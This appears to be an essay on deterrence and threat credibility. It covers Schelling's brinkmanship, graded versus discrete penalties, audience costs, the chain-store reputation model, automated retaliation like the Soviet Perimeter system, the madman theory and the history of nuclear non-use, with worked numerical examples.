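Schelling pointed out that one act can be both limited retaliation and brinkmanship. If a country exploded a nuclear weapon on its enemy's territory, it would damage the enemy and also raise the danger of all-out war for both sides, because nobody would know exactly what would happen next. A country that intends only limited retaliation may therefore engage in brinkmanship without meaning to.

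### A punishment that leaves something to protect

*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) models an aggressor that demands continuing payments from a victim. The aggressor can start a war that would hurt both sides, and neither can commit in advance to what it will do. If the only choices are peace and war, the aggressor gets nothing, because the victim can safely stop paying, knowing that a war would only add to the aggressor's losses.

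The result changes if the aggressor can take a visible action that leads to war only with some probability. Schwarz and Sonin found an equilibrium in which the victim pays and the aggressor takes the risky action whenever the payments stop. Neither side gains by departing from this pattern. If the aggressor ever lets a missed payment go unpunished, the victim never pays again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aggressor would lose 100 in a war, that the future payments are worth 20 to it, and that the action carries a 5 per cent risk of war. If the aggressor does nothing about a missed payment, it gets nothing from then on. If it acts, the risk of war means an average loss of 5, but it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the payments, which is worth 19. Acting therefore brings an average gain of 14, so the victim should expect the aggressor to act. If the action made war certain,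 the aggressor would lose 100 and receive no more payments.

Under suitable conditions, the aggressor can extract nearly as much as the victim would lose in a war. But the model also has an equilibrium in which the victim gives up nothing, and it doesn't determine which outcome will occur. The model therefore shows that a small risk of war can support a threat that certain war can't, but not that it will.

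Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the idea with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in eighteenth-century London. He had copies of secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain, and he demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything might have made him a despised traitor in both countries, so the French didn't take his threat seriously. He then published a pamphlet with a few extracts and vague hints. Each hint did a little harm and made the English more likely to try to steal the rest. France let him stay and paid him an allowance.

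They apply the same reasoning to a manager whose only sanction is dismissal. The worker needs to do only enough that the manager would be no better off firing him. A manager with smaller penalties can get more work out of him, even if she never has to use them.

### Paying for a threat in instalments

A threatener may also benefit from spreading its own costs over several stages, even if the penalty is not divided. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, used this idea to explain why defendants pay to settle lawsuits that would cost the plaintiff more than she could expect to win.

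Suppose a plaintiff has a claim worth 70, and taking it to judgment would cost each side 100. If she had to pay the 100 all at once, she would lose 30 by suing. The defendant knows this and would offer nothing to settle.

Now suppose each side's costs come in two stages of 50, and the plaintiff can drop the case between them. Grundfest and Huang (2006) solve Bebchuk's model by backward induction, starting from the second stage. By then, the plaintiff has already spent her first 50 and can't get it back. She can win 70 by spending another 50, so she would go on, and she would accept any settlement above 20. The defendant faces a judgment of 70 and another 50 in costs, so he would pay up to 120. If they have equal bargaining power, they settle halfway, at 70.

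At the first stage, the plaintiff can therefore spend 50 to reach a settlement of 70, so her threat to sue is now credible. She would accept anything above 20 to settle at once, and the defendant would pay up to 120 to avoid 50 in costs followed by a settlement of 70. They again settle at 70, and neither spends anything on the lawsuit.

The threat becomes credible because the plaintiff no longer counts the costs she has already paid. Its credibility also depends on her bargaining power. If the defendant could make her settle for 20 at the second stage, she wouldn't spend 50 to get there. In a companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk found that dividing the costs more finely may help the plaintiff and can never hurt her.

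That finding doesn't always hold if the parties learn something between the stages, such as the court ruling that Grundfest and Huang added. Suppose the ruling in this example is equally likely to make the claim worth 95 or 45. If it is worth 45, the plaintiff won't spend another 50 on it, so she drops the case. If it is worth 95, she settles for 95. Her average return is 47.5, which doesn't cover the first 50, so her original threat isn't credible even though the claim is still worth 70 on average.

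Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, reject Bebchuk's conclusion. They argue that paying costs in stages makes unprofitable defences credible, but not unprofitable suits. Bebchuk's model is therefore a disputed explanation of why defendants settle, although its reasoning about costs already paid also applies to threats outside court.

### Where graded threats go wrong

A threat that everyone believes can still fail to deter if the penalty is too small. If an offence is worth 4 to the target and brings a certain penalty of 3, the target gains 1 from each offence and will keep offending, even though the threatener carries out the threat every time.

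The threatener can raise the penalty above 4, or increase it with each repeated offence, but it may not know how much the target gains from the offence. Larger penalties also usually hurt the threatener more, which makes them harder to carry out, the problem that small penalties were meant to solve.

Small risks also add up. If each step carries a 5 per cent risk of war, ten steps carry a risk of about 40 per cent. Schelling considered forcing an enemy to act by imposing a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week that it refused, which would add up to about 41 per cent over a year. He accepted that this makes sense only if the enemy can comply soon enough to keep the total risk tolerable. The enemy may instead hold out, hoping the threatener will back down first.

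Targets that comply also bear some of the risk. Schelling imagined a driver who speeds up dangerously to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands what the driver wants.

Theorists disagree about how easily a limited fight escalates. Some regard escalation as largely automatic once fighting starts. In Kilgour and Zagare's game, leaders can stop escalation, but limited wars arise mostly from mistakes. The challenger expects the defender to concede, meets limited resistance instead, and stops there because it expects the defender to match any escalation. Their examples include the Fashoda crisis of 1898 between Britain and France and the Korean crisis of 1950. If they are right, fear of further escalation keeps the fighting limited, so a graded response is safest when the threatener can also make a believable threat to escalate.

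The two sides may also disagree about what counts as proportionate. With a fixed penalty, observers only have to decide whether the target crossed the line, but with a graded one they also have to judge how serious the offence was and whether the response matched it. A government that jams another country's radar and loses a ship in return might consider the response excessive, while the other country considers it restrained. Each may then treat the other's response as a new offence.

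A threatener that wants to avoid trouble can use the same uncertainty to claim that a token penalty was all the offence deserved. The American plan to adjust Marshall aid had this weakness.

### A clear trigger with a graded response

A threatener can avoid some of these problems by combining a clear trigger with a graded response. For example, it won't go to war over the drunken soldiers who wander across a border, because it loses only 1 by ignoring them. But it can arrest them and lodge a protest, which would lose it perhaps 0.5. It can expel a larger group by force, and go to war only over an invasion. The border is still the trigger, so nobody has to judge how serious a crossing was to know that one occurred. Because the response is graded, the threatener never has to choose between war and doing nothing.

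The threatener should fix at least the first few responses in advance. If it decides each case as it comes, it will be tempted to judge that every crossing deserves the mildest response. It also needs to make these early responses severe enough that the target doesn't simply accept them and cross anyway.

Threats against the largest offences are still hard to make credible. The response an invasion calls for may hurt the threatener more than backing down would, and a record of arresting stray soldiers is weak evidence that it would fight a war. To make these threats credible, the threatener must still either rely on a risk it doesn't fully control or bind itself beforehand.

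## Ways of binding oneself to a threat

A leader can increase the loss from backing down by making the threat in public. If voters dislike leaders who abandon their threats, backing down hurts the leader politically. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. In the two-step game, it adds to *r*, the threatener's loss from backing down. Suppose a government would lose 2 by letting an offence pass and 6 by responding, so its threat is empty. If it also expects an audience cost of 5, it would lose 7 by backing down, so it will respond.

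The political scientist James Fearon, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), modelled a crisis in which two leaders confront each other in public. At each moment either can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down rises as the confrontation goes on. Suppose the cost starts at zero and rises by 1 a week. The government above would rather back down than fight for the first four weeks, but after that it would rather fight.

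Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, describe two ways this could help a leader. A leader who accepts the risk of punishment probably means what he says. If he stays in the confrontation long enough, he may also acquire a reason to fight that he didn't have at the start, and an opponent who sees this happening should give way. But both leaders may acquire such a reason before either learns which of them is more resolute, and then they go to war. Fearon expected democracies to prevail more often in crises because their leaders answer to voters.

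The leader becomes a little more committed each week, but the threat is discrete because it is always a threat of the same war. An audience cost, like a pledge of reputation, works best with a clear trigger.

### Paying later or paying now

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this method tying hands and contrasted it with sinking costs. A threatener that ties its hands suffers a loss only if it backs down, whereas one that sinks costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, bears the loss at once, whatever happens afterwards.

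A pure sunk cost changes neither *r* nor *c*, so it works only as evidence of resolve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the offence itself would do the threatener 5 of damage. An irresolute threatener, with *r* at 2 and *c* at 6, would back down and lose 7 in all. A resolute one, with *r* at 8 and the same *c*, would respond and lose 11. If the resolute one spends 8 on a military exercise and the target complies as a result, it ends up 3 better off. The irresolute one won't copy the exercise, because it would spend 8 to save 7. It would copy an exercise that cost 6, so the target would learn nothing from seeing one.

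Tying hands seems to require less of the threatener. An audience cost of more than 4 would make even the irresolute threatener respond, and the threatener doesn't incur that cost if the target complies. Fearon found that tying hands gives leaders a better result on average than sinking costs, but with a greater risk of war. Many actions do some of both. Mobilizing an army costs money immediately, and sending it home without a concession may be humiliating.

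Sunk costs depend less on a clear line, since the target can see that the threatener has spent a lot of money without knowing exactly where the trigger is. They can support either kind of threat.

### Do voters punish empty threats?

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished its leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. Marc Trachtenberg reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in his 2012 study *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*.

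One reason is that leaders avoid the kind of threat the theory depends on. Snyder and Borghard cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that no threat in the twentieth-century crises they studied created a commitment the threatener didn't already have. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" and left the trigger, the time and the response open. They didn't want to commit themselves before they had used the crisis to find out how far the other side would go.

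Besides denying that the offence counted, a leader who has made a vague threat can back out by saying that the opponent has made a concession elsewhere, or that a boycott was the promised response. He can also say that the facts have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending MiG fighters there. Leaders often seem to deliberately keep *a* low, where *a* is the chance that observers agree that the target crossed the line.

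Voters also care more about the policy than about whether the leader kept his word. During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, the British government published its uncompromising letters to France, and observers thought this had committed it to standing firm. But the public was already furious about French encroachment on the Nile, while the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible. Giving way would probably have hurt him politically even if he had published nothing. An audience cost in Fearon's sense includes only the additional political damage from having made the threat.

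Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that if audience costs are large, leaders will avoid bluffing, so historians will rarely see a leader punished for backing down. Survey experiments also find that people disapprove of imaginary leaders who back down. But Snyder and Borghard answer that the mechanism requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and everyone can see the consequences. The historical record doesn't rule out small audience costs, but it makes it hard to believe that they usually decide crises.

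Small audience costs are more useful for graded threats. The donor in the earlier example would lose 6 by ending all aid and 0.5 by trimming it. If it would lose only 0.2 by ignoring a misuse, an audience cost of 0.5 raises that loss, *r*, to 0.7, which is enough to make it trim the aid but far too little to make it end the aid. Voters would still have to notice the misuse, and they are less likely to notice a minor one.

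### Soldiers, agents and laws

A tripwire is a small force stationed abroad that is too weak to stop an attack but is meant to make the attack harder to ignore. If the attacker has to kill American soldiers to take West Berlin, an American president who does nothing has left those deaths unanswered as well as abandoning the city, so the tripwire raises *r*. A tripwire suits a discrete threat, because killing soldiers is a conspicuous offence. It doesn't help much against salami tactics, since an opponent can close a road or build a wall without touching the soldiers.

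Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states don't deploy small forces to tie their own hands. He finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe for that purpose, and he doubts that opponents often believe a few deaths would force a country into war. A small force might still act as a tripwire even if the government sent it for another reason, but if Reiter is right about what opponents believe, that won't happen often.

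Reiter argues more broadly that leaders value the freedom to stay out of "the wrong war" more than they value extra credibility. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a member stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. When leaders want to strengthen a commitment, they tend to sink costs or to tie their hands only as tightly as they think they must. This evidence about what states choose doesn't show that tied hands would fail to deter, and Reiter thinks states avoid some of these devices because they would work.

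A threatener can also hand the decision to someone who will want to respond. A city that dislikes towing its voters' cars can hire a firm that earns a fee for each tow. In the military version, called pre-delegation, a government authorizes lower-level commanders to use certain weapons under conditions it sets beforehand. Delegation is safer with a discrete threat, because an agent who is free to choose the penalty may choose a harsher one than the government wanted. It also works badly if the target can appeal to whoever hired the agent. A leader can feign madness to seem like someone who would welcome the fight, but Reiter finds that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried this without success.

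Legislation is better suited to graded threats. A law can remove much of officials' discretion by requiring them to impose one penalty for a first offence and a larger one for the next, as parking rules do. To let an offence pass, the government would have to break the law or get it repealed, and explain why. The commitment is weaker if the legislature can change the law quickly, or if officials decide for themselves whether an offence took place.

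### Leaving it to a machine

The most complete way to bind oneself is to remove the option of backing down. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, for which Schelling was an adviser, a computer is set to destroy humanity if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. It then no longer matters whether *r* is greater than *c*, because nobody chooses whether to carry out the threat. But the device in the film deters nobody, because the Soviets have kept it secret.

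The Soviet Union later built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion and evidence that the military command no longer existed. If it found both, three officers in a deep bunker were to fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles.

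Reiter denies that Perimeter gave a computer the power to start a nuclear war, because of the three officers. Perimeter combined automation with delegation. It also addressed a somewhat different doubt from the one in the two-step game. An enemy might hope to destroy the Soviet leadership before it could give an order. Perimeter helped to show that the country could still respond, whatever its leaders would have wanted.

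An automatic response can be graded. A speed camera, for example, can issue fines that rise with the driver's speed. But the machine has to be able to measure the offence, and speed is easier to measure than hostile intent.

### Committing to a signal

A law or a machine could also control what a threatener does before a challenge but leave the threatener free to choose its response afterwards. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement. Before the threatener knows its resolve, meaning how much it will care about a future dispute, it adopts a public rule that assigns a costly action to each level of resolve. It then learns its resolve and takes the prescribed action. The target sees the action and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the threatener can still fight or back down.

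One of their illustrations shows how the rule saves money. The threatener holds territory worth 3 to a resolute threatener and 0.8 to an irresolute one. After allowing for the costs of war and the chance of losing, fighting is worth 0.3 to the resolute threatener and −1.02 to the irresolute one. Giving up the territory is worth zero, so only the resolute threatener would fight. Two-thirds of possible attackers would stay away if they were sure of meeting resistance. An irresolute threatener that passed for resolute would therefore keep its territory two-thirds of the time, which is worth 0.53 on average. Without a rule, a resolute threatener has to spend that much to show that it isn't bluffing.

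With a rule, the irresolute threatener can't copy the resolute one, so the two only have to act in visibly different ways. The least expensive action, at 0.1, is enough. The threatener can save even more by assigning this action to whichever level of resolve is less likely. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be resolute, it should commit to spending 0.1 when it is irresolute and nothing when it is resolute, so that doing nothing signals resolve. Its average spending is then 0.02, compared with about 0.43 without a rule.

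Sawada and colleagues find that this arrangement is better for the threatener than audience costs too small to prevent bluffing, but worse than audience costs large enough to prevent it. They regard large audience costs as rare, partly because of work by Snyder and Borghard and by Trachtenberg. They also find that being able to create larger audience costs can leave a government worse off. If the costs are still too small to prevent bluffing, raising them only makes bluffers lose more when they back down.

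This is a formal argument for committing to a schedule in advance. The schedule is graded in that the action depends on resolve, but the actions are signals, and the model does not cover graded penalties. The model also has only two levels of resolve, so the best schedule contains only two actions. It is therefore weak support for the idea that graded threats are easier to believe.

The rule is also hard to enforce, because it has to apply to the government's real resolve. Outsiders can't check that, and a government that turns out to be irresolute would have every reason to claim otherwise. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or algorithms could enforce the rule, and they cite the American DEFCON system, which ties military readiness to the level of threat. But a threat level is easier to write into a regulation than a government's willingness to fight. The alert during the Cuban missile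 crisis was certainly a costly signal. It was using up spare parts, so McNamara wanted the bomber force to stand down as soon as possible, though he also warned that the Soviets would notice any reduction in the alert.

### False alarms

Automatic rules also depend on correct information. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false. Within two years the Soviet Union had deployed Perimeter, according to a book extract in Engadget, *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*. An analysis by RAND, an American research organization, treats a false indication of attack in Perimeter as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

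If the evidence is noisy, a sharp trigger will sometimes punish the innocent or miss the guilty, and moving the trigger reduces one error but increases the other. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies this trade-off for an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. In one example with four members, each votes to retaliate with probability 0.85 after a real attack and 0.05 if there was no attack, and the members make their mistakes independently.

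Suppose the alliance faces 1,000 suspicious incidents, ten of which are real attacks. The number of attacks is invented, but the percentages follow from Aambø's formulas.

| Votes needed | Chance of retaliation after a real attack | Chance of retaliation after a false alarm | Wrongful retaliations in 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% | 184 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 14 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% | 0.5 |
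| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% | 0.006 |

Even if retaliation required two votes, the alliance would retaliate wrongly more often than rightly, because real attacks are so rare. Aambø nevertheless prefers the two-vote rule because it has the largest gap between the chance of a correct retaliation and the chance of a wrongful one. That gap is *p* − *q* in the condition for deterring a target that fears punishment even if it complies. If the target would gain 4 from an attack and the penalty is 10, the gap must exceed 0.4. All four rules meet that condition, so the alliance could require unanimity and almost eliminate wrongful retaliation. If the target would gain 9, only the two-vote rule deters it.

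So the best rule depends on how tempted the target is and how bad a mistake would be. Aambø's measure gives a missed attack and a wrongful retaliation equal weight, so it leaves out the second factor. Across 13 sets of assumptions about the members, the two-vote rule led to retaliation after 92 per cent of attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms. Aambø presents the results as illustrative, but 12 per cent would be a terrible error rate for nuclear weapons.

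The independence assumption also makes the voting rules look more reliable than they are, as Aambø acknowledges. If all four members rely on the same faulty satellite, they will all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, every rule has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so requiring unanimity does not reduce false alarms.

In a graded response, each vote might add a penalty of 2.5, up to the full 10. The average penalty is then 8.5 for an attacker and 0.5 for an innocent party, compared with 9.88 and 0.14 under the two-vote rule. The graded response therefore deters less and does more harm to the innocent on average. But an innocent party suffers the full penalty only about six times in a million, compared with 14 times in a thousand under the two-vote rule. The two-vote rule is probably better for parking fines, but the case for grading is much stronger when a penalty cannot be reversed.

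### The commitment trap

A threatener may regret having bound itself even when it has identified the offence correctly. Scott Sagan called this the commitment trap in "The Commitment Trap" (2000), where he opposed American threats to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. He argued that if such a threat failed to deter an attack, a president who would otherwise have chosen a conventional response might feel obliged to use nuclear weapons to keep American threats credible.

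The illustration from Sawada and colleagues shows why a sensible government might bind itself to a threat it won't want to carry out. With an audience cost above 1.02, even the irresolute threatener will fight. It keeps its territory against two-thirds of possible attackers, which is worth 0.53 on average. The other third attack anyway, and those wars reduce its average payoff by 0.34. The net gain is 0.19, so it is right to bind itself beforehand, even though every war it fights is worse for it than giving up the territory.

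Suppose the threatener is as likely to be resolute as irresolute. With the rule for signals, the probability of war is about 17 per cent, because only a resolute threatener fights. With the large audience cost, it is about 33 per cent. An audience cost of at most 0.6 is too small to make an irresolute threatener fight, but the probability of war is still about 29 per cent. This is because an irresolute threatener sometimes bluffs, so more attackers test the threat, and some of them face a resolute threatener, who fights.

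A graded threat makes the trap less dangerous at the start, when the government has bound itself only to a protest or a small sanction. But if the target keeps going, a schedule that fixes every step in advance can lead to the same war.

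## Resolve, reputation and acts without precedent

A target may believe a threatener that hasn't bound itself, because the threatener carried out its earlier threats. A city that towed every overstaying car last month doesn't need a new law to convince drivers this month. It also has a reason to keep towing, because drivers would notice if it stopped. Schelling thought the United States had commitments in so many places mainly because, if it didn't react in one place, the Soviets wouldn't believe it would react in the next.

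When a state threatens something it has never done, its record does not directly make the threat credible. Explaining how a record makes any threat credible is also harder than it looks.

### The chain-store problem

The standard example comes from Selten (1974), *The Chain Store Paradox*, in which a chain of shops faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one after another. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave the game simple payoffs. If the competitor stays out, it gets zero and the chain earns *a*, which is more than 1. If the competitor enters and the chain gives way, the competitor gains *b*, which is between zero and 1, and the chain gets zero. If the chain starts a price war instead, the competitor loses 1 − *b* and the chain loses 1.

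Each town is a copy of the two-step game. The competitor gains *b* from defiance (*g* = *b*), and a price war takes 1 away from that gain (*h* = 1), so it should stay out if it thinks the chance of a price war is above *b*. A price war costs the chain 1 (*c* = 1), and giving way costs it nothing (*r* = 0) unless the news hurts it in other towns.

One would expect the chain to fight early competitors to scare off later ones. But suppose there are twenty towns. In the last one, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it gives way and the competitor enters. A price war in the nineteenth can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten found this disturbing because sensible people plainly wouldn't play that way, and he suggested that explaining their behaviour would take a theory of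 limited rationality.

### How a small doubt restores the threat

Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational but changed what the competitors know. The chain is either weak, with the payoffs above, or tough, meaning it would rather fight than give way. A tough chain may have lower costs than anyone realises, or its owner may enjoy price wars. The competitors think the chain is probably weak, but they aren't sure.

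A competitor stays out if it believes the probability that the chain is tough is greater than *b* to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of towns left, including the present one. At exactly that value it is indifferent. With *b* at 0.5, the thresholds are as follows.

| Encounters left | Belief that keeps a competitor out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

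In the last town only a tough chain fights, so the competitor stays out only if its belief that the chain is tough exceeds *b*, as in the two-step game. With two towns left, a weak chain may fight to look tough in the last one. It would gain nothing from a price war that left the last competitor's belief below 0.5, because that competitor would enter anyway. If a price war always left the belief above 0.5, the last competitor would certainly stay out, so every weak chain would fight and competitors would learn nothing from a fight. In equilibrium, therefore, a weak chain that starts with a low reputation fights just often enough for a price war to raise the belief to exactly 0.5.

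This determines how often the competitor should expect a price war. If the belief is 0.2, a price war can raise it to 0.5 only if the overall chance of one is 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent. That is less than *b*, so the competitor enters. If the belief is 0.3, the chance is 60 per cent and the competitor stays out. The threshold between entering and staying out is 0.25, which is *b* squared. Repeating the argument one town at a time gives the other values.

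Suppose the belief that the chain is strong starts at 0.1, there are twenty towns, and *a* is 2. Competitors stay out of the first seventeen. If one entered the first town by mistake, even a weak chain would fight. It would lose 1 by fighting, but giving way in any town would show everyone that it was weak, and if it gave way in the first it would lose 2 in each of the next sixteen. So its *r* is 32 and its *c* is 1. A competitor first enters when three towns are left. If the chain fights, the belief rises to 0.25, and after a second price war it rises to 0.5.

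The chain has no record for most of this game because nobody challenges it in the first seventeen towns, so the belief stays at 0.1. How much the chain still has to lose deters the early competitors. A long peace can therefore mean that a threat is working without being evidence that the threatener would carry it out.

A weak chain can deter its rivals even when they all know it is weak. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that each rival only has to doubt whether the others know. The chain might then fight one rival to impress the others, so a rival that knows the truth still stays out.

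The result depends on some strong assumptions. Kreps and Wilson admit that reputation is so powerful in their model partly because a single concession destroys it. They allow only two kinds of chain, although they report that a companion article by Milgrom and Roberts (1982) allows a continuous range. More worryingly, they suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and game theory provides no way to tell which doubt is realistic.

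The challenger may also have a reputation to build. When one competitor faces the chain repeatedly and might itself be tough, both may fight on at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first. Each round they fight raises both reputations. Two rival states seem closer to this case than to a chain facing a series of shopkeepers, so a policy of punishing every small offence can start a long contest.

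### What small penalties can prove

The number of encounters matters more in this model than their size. Kreps and Wilson found that splitting the same total stake into smaller, more frequent encounters strengthens deterrence. With the belief at 0.1 and *b* at 0.5, a competitor starts entering when three encounters are left. Those three account for 30 per cent of the total stake if there are ten encounters, and 3 per cent if there are a hundred. If there is only one encounter, the competitor enters at once, because the belief would have to be 0.5 to keep it out.

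This is a good argument for graded threats. A threatener that answers a series of small offences has many chances to look resolute. One that threatens a single huge penalty has none beforehand, and if the penalty is general war, it may have no later dispute in which to enjoy its reputation. (The penalties in the model are small and repeated, but they don't grow with the offence.)

But small penalties mostly show a willingness to impose small penalties. In the earlier example, a response costs the threatener 6 and the target thinks *r* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, so *p* is 0.5. If the target then sees the threatener carry out a penalty that cost 0.5, this rules out only values of *r* below 0.5, and *p* rises to 0.52. Twenty more penalties of the same size leave it at 0.52. A single penalty that cost 5 would have raised it to 0.86.

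Even that is generous, because it assumes that *r* is the same in both disputes and that the threatener wasn't acting just to look resolved. A donor that trims its aid twenty times will convince the recipient that it will trim aid again, but will hardly convince the recipient that it will go to war.

### Believing in an act without precedent

Some threats are credible even though they have no precedent. No country has answered a nuclear attack on its own cities with nuclear weapons, but few governments would count on a country attacked this way to hold back, largely because of the interests at stake. Schelling thought that deterrence abroad often depended on giving other places "some of the status of California", so that an opponent would expect the United States to defend them as it would its own territory.

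A country can be committed to defending another without a treaty. When China attacked India in 1962, the United States had at most a slight commitment to defend India. Yet Schelling thought it might prove virtually as committed as if it had signed a treaty, because it couldn't let China learn that it could safely seize large parts of the world. He called this kind of commitment a prediction more than a policy. An opponent's assumptions can also make a threat credible. Western officials long treated every part of the Communist bloc as if it belonged to the Soviet Union the way California belongs to the United States. This made Soviet threats to defend the bloc credible, though Moscow had done little to make them so.

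But a state with a strong interest at stake may not choose the particular act it has threatened. A government that badly wants to save an ally, for example, may still prefer to use conventional forces.

Preparation is a more specific signal. During the crises over Quemoy in the 1950s, the United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) had no doubt that this was meant as a threat. The shipment showed that American forces could fire nuclear shells at an invasion fleet, but not that the president would let them, which was never tested because China didn't invade.

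Preparations can also contradict a threat. In the 1960s the official Soviet position was that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, which would have been useless in such a war. Schelling reasonably took the aircraft as better evidence than the official position.

As evidence of resolve, conduct in similar but smaller matters has the same weakness as small penalties. American troops fought hard in Korea, which was evidence that the United States would accept heavy losses for a distant country. But the war was poor evidence that the United States would use nuclear weapons for one, since it never used them there. The more people see nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons, the less they can infer about nuclear use from anything a state does without them.

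A rule that removes choice may make a threat credible without a record of similar acts, but only if the opponent believes the rule will be followed. Schelling mentions a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. A 1940 Swiss order told every soldier that any announcement of surrender was enemy propaganda. These rules probably helped, but they required soldiers to defend their own country, which many would have done anyway. A rule requiring the first use of nuclear weapons would be as untested as the act itself. The opponent would suspect that the government would find a way to give it what Schelling's children called "one more chance". Fully automatic retaliation would remove that suspicion only if the opponent believed that nobody could switch it off.

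### The madman idea

The tough chain in the Kreps-Wilson model may simply like fighting. The madman theory is the same idea applied to a head of government. It holds that opponents will believe a ruinous threat if they think the leader making it is irrational.

Schelling took his illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who makes explosives for anarchists walks past the London police unharmed, because he carries some in his pocket and they believe he would blow himself up to avoid arrest. He can't have done this before, so the police rely entirely on their impression of his character.

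In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, they would burn and Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Richard Nixon, the politician most associated with the idea, wanted Communist governments to think him too volatile to provoke. In October 1969 he ordered a secret worldwide alert of American forces, including B-52 bombers, without telling even his most senior commanders why. He may have wanted to frighten the Soviet Union into helping to end the Vietnam War, or to deter it from attacking China. Historians haven't settled which, so Soviet leaders can't have found the demand very clear. Reiter counts both Khrushchev's and Nixon's attempts as failures.

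Schelling was sceptical for a more practical reason. A government that has to look responsible in the rest of its foreign policy can't keep up an appearance of impulsiveness forever. He thought the United States was rich and mature enough to arrange a convincing sequence of responses instead of leaving its enemies to guess at a president's temper.

A madman also has trouble assuring opponents that he will spare them if they comply. Suppose a reputation for instability raises the chance that a leader will punish defiance from 0.3 to 0.6, but also raises the chance that he will attack an opponent who complies from zero to 0.3. Complying still lowers the target's risk by only 0.3, so the target has no more reason to comply than before.

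Judging by the chain-store numbers, pretending to be mad is more likely to work when a leader threatens something he can do repeatedly, such as breaking off talks, than when he threatens nuclear war, which he can't demonstrate beforehand. With ten encounters left and *b* at 0.5, opponents need only think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that he is mad, because he can reinforce the suspicion with small outbursts along the way. With one encounter left, they have to think him more likely mad than sane.

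Even a sober government can lead others to believe it might act on impulse. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Schelling noted that this threat probably contradicted the administration's own policy of proportionate responses, but he found it not entirely incredible, since no government could guarantee its own moderation in such a crisis.

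### A record of not using nuclear weapons

Nuclear threats have a further problem because states have repeatedly passed up chances to carry them out. Schelling traced how this happened. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons and wanted to remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Later that year an official policy paper described them as being as available as other munitions. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

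Schelling read these statements as attempts to weaken a taboo that was already restraining the people who made them. By 1964 President Johnson was treating the taboo as an achievement. He said that no nation had used nuclear weapons against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling was struck that Johnson counted the years of restraint, as an investment that anyone who used a nuclear weapon would destroy.

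Each war fought without nuclear weapons added to the record of non-use. Schelling (2005) recalled that Golda Meir didn't authorise their use in 1973 against Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal, although the armies were perfect targets with no civilians nearby. He found it most astonishing that the Soviet Union fought a long and disastrous war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

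An invented example shows how a record of not using nuclear weapons can weaken a threat to use them. Suppose a target thinks a nuclear-armed state is equally likely to be one that would use nuclear weapons in half of the wars it was losing or one that never would. The target then puts the probability of use in the next losing war, *p*, at 0.25. If the state loses four wars without using them, *p* falls to about 0.03. If the target would gain 4 by defying the threat and lose 100 in a nuclear attack, the threat deters it only when *p* is above about 0.04. The threat would therefore deter the target at the start but not after the four wars.

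The record of non-use also gives a threatener more to lose by using nuclear weapons, because it would break a tradition that protects its own cities. The same history therefore makes the line against nuclear use clearer and a threat to cross it harder to believe. Dulles could have restored the threat's credibility only by carrying it out. Schelling thought Dulles might have seen Quemoy as a superb opportunity to do so, because a few small weapons fired at an invasion fleet would have killed no civilians.

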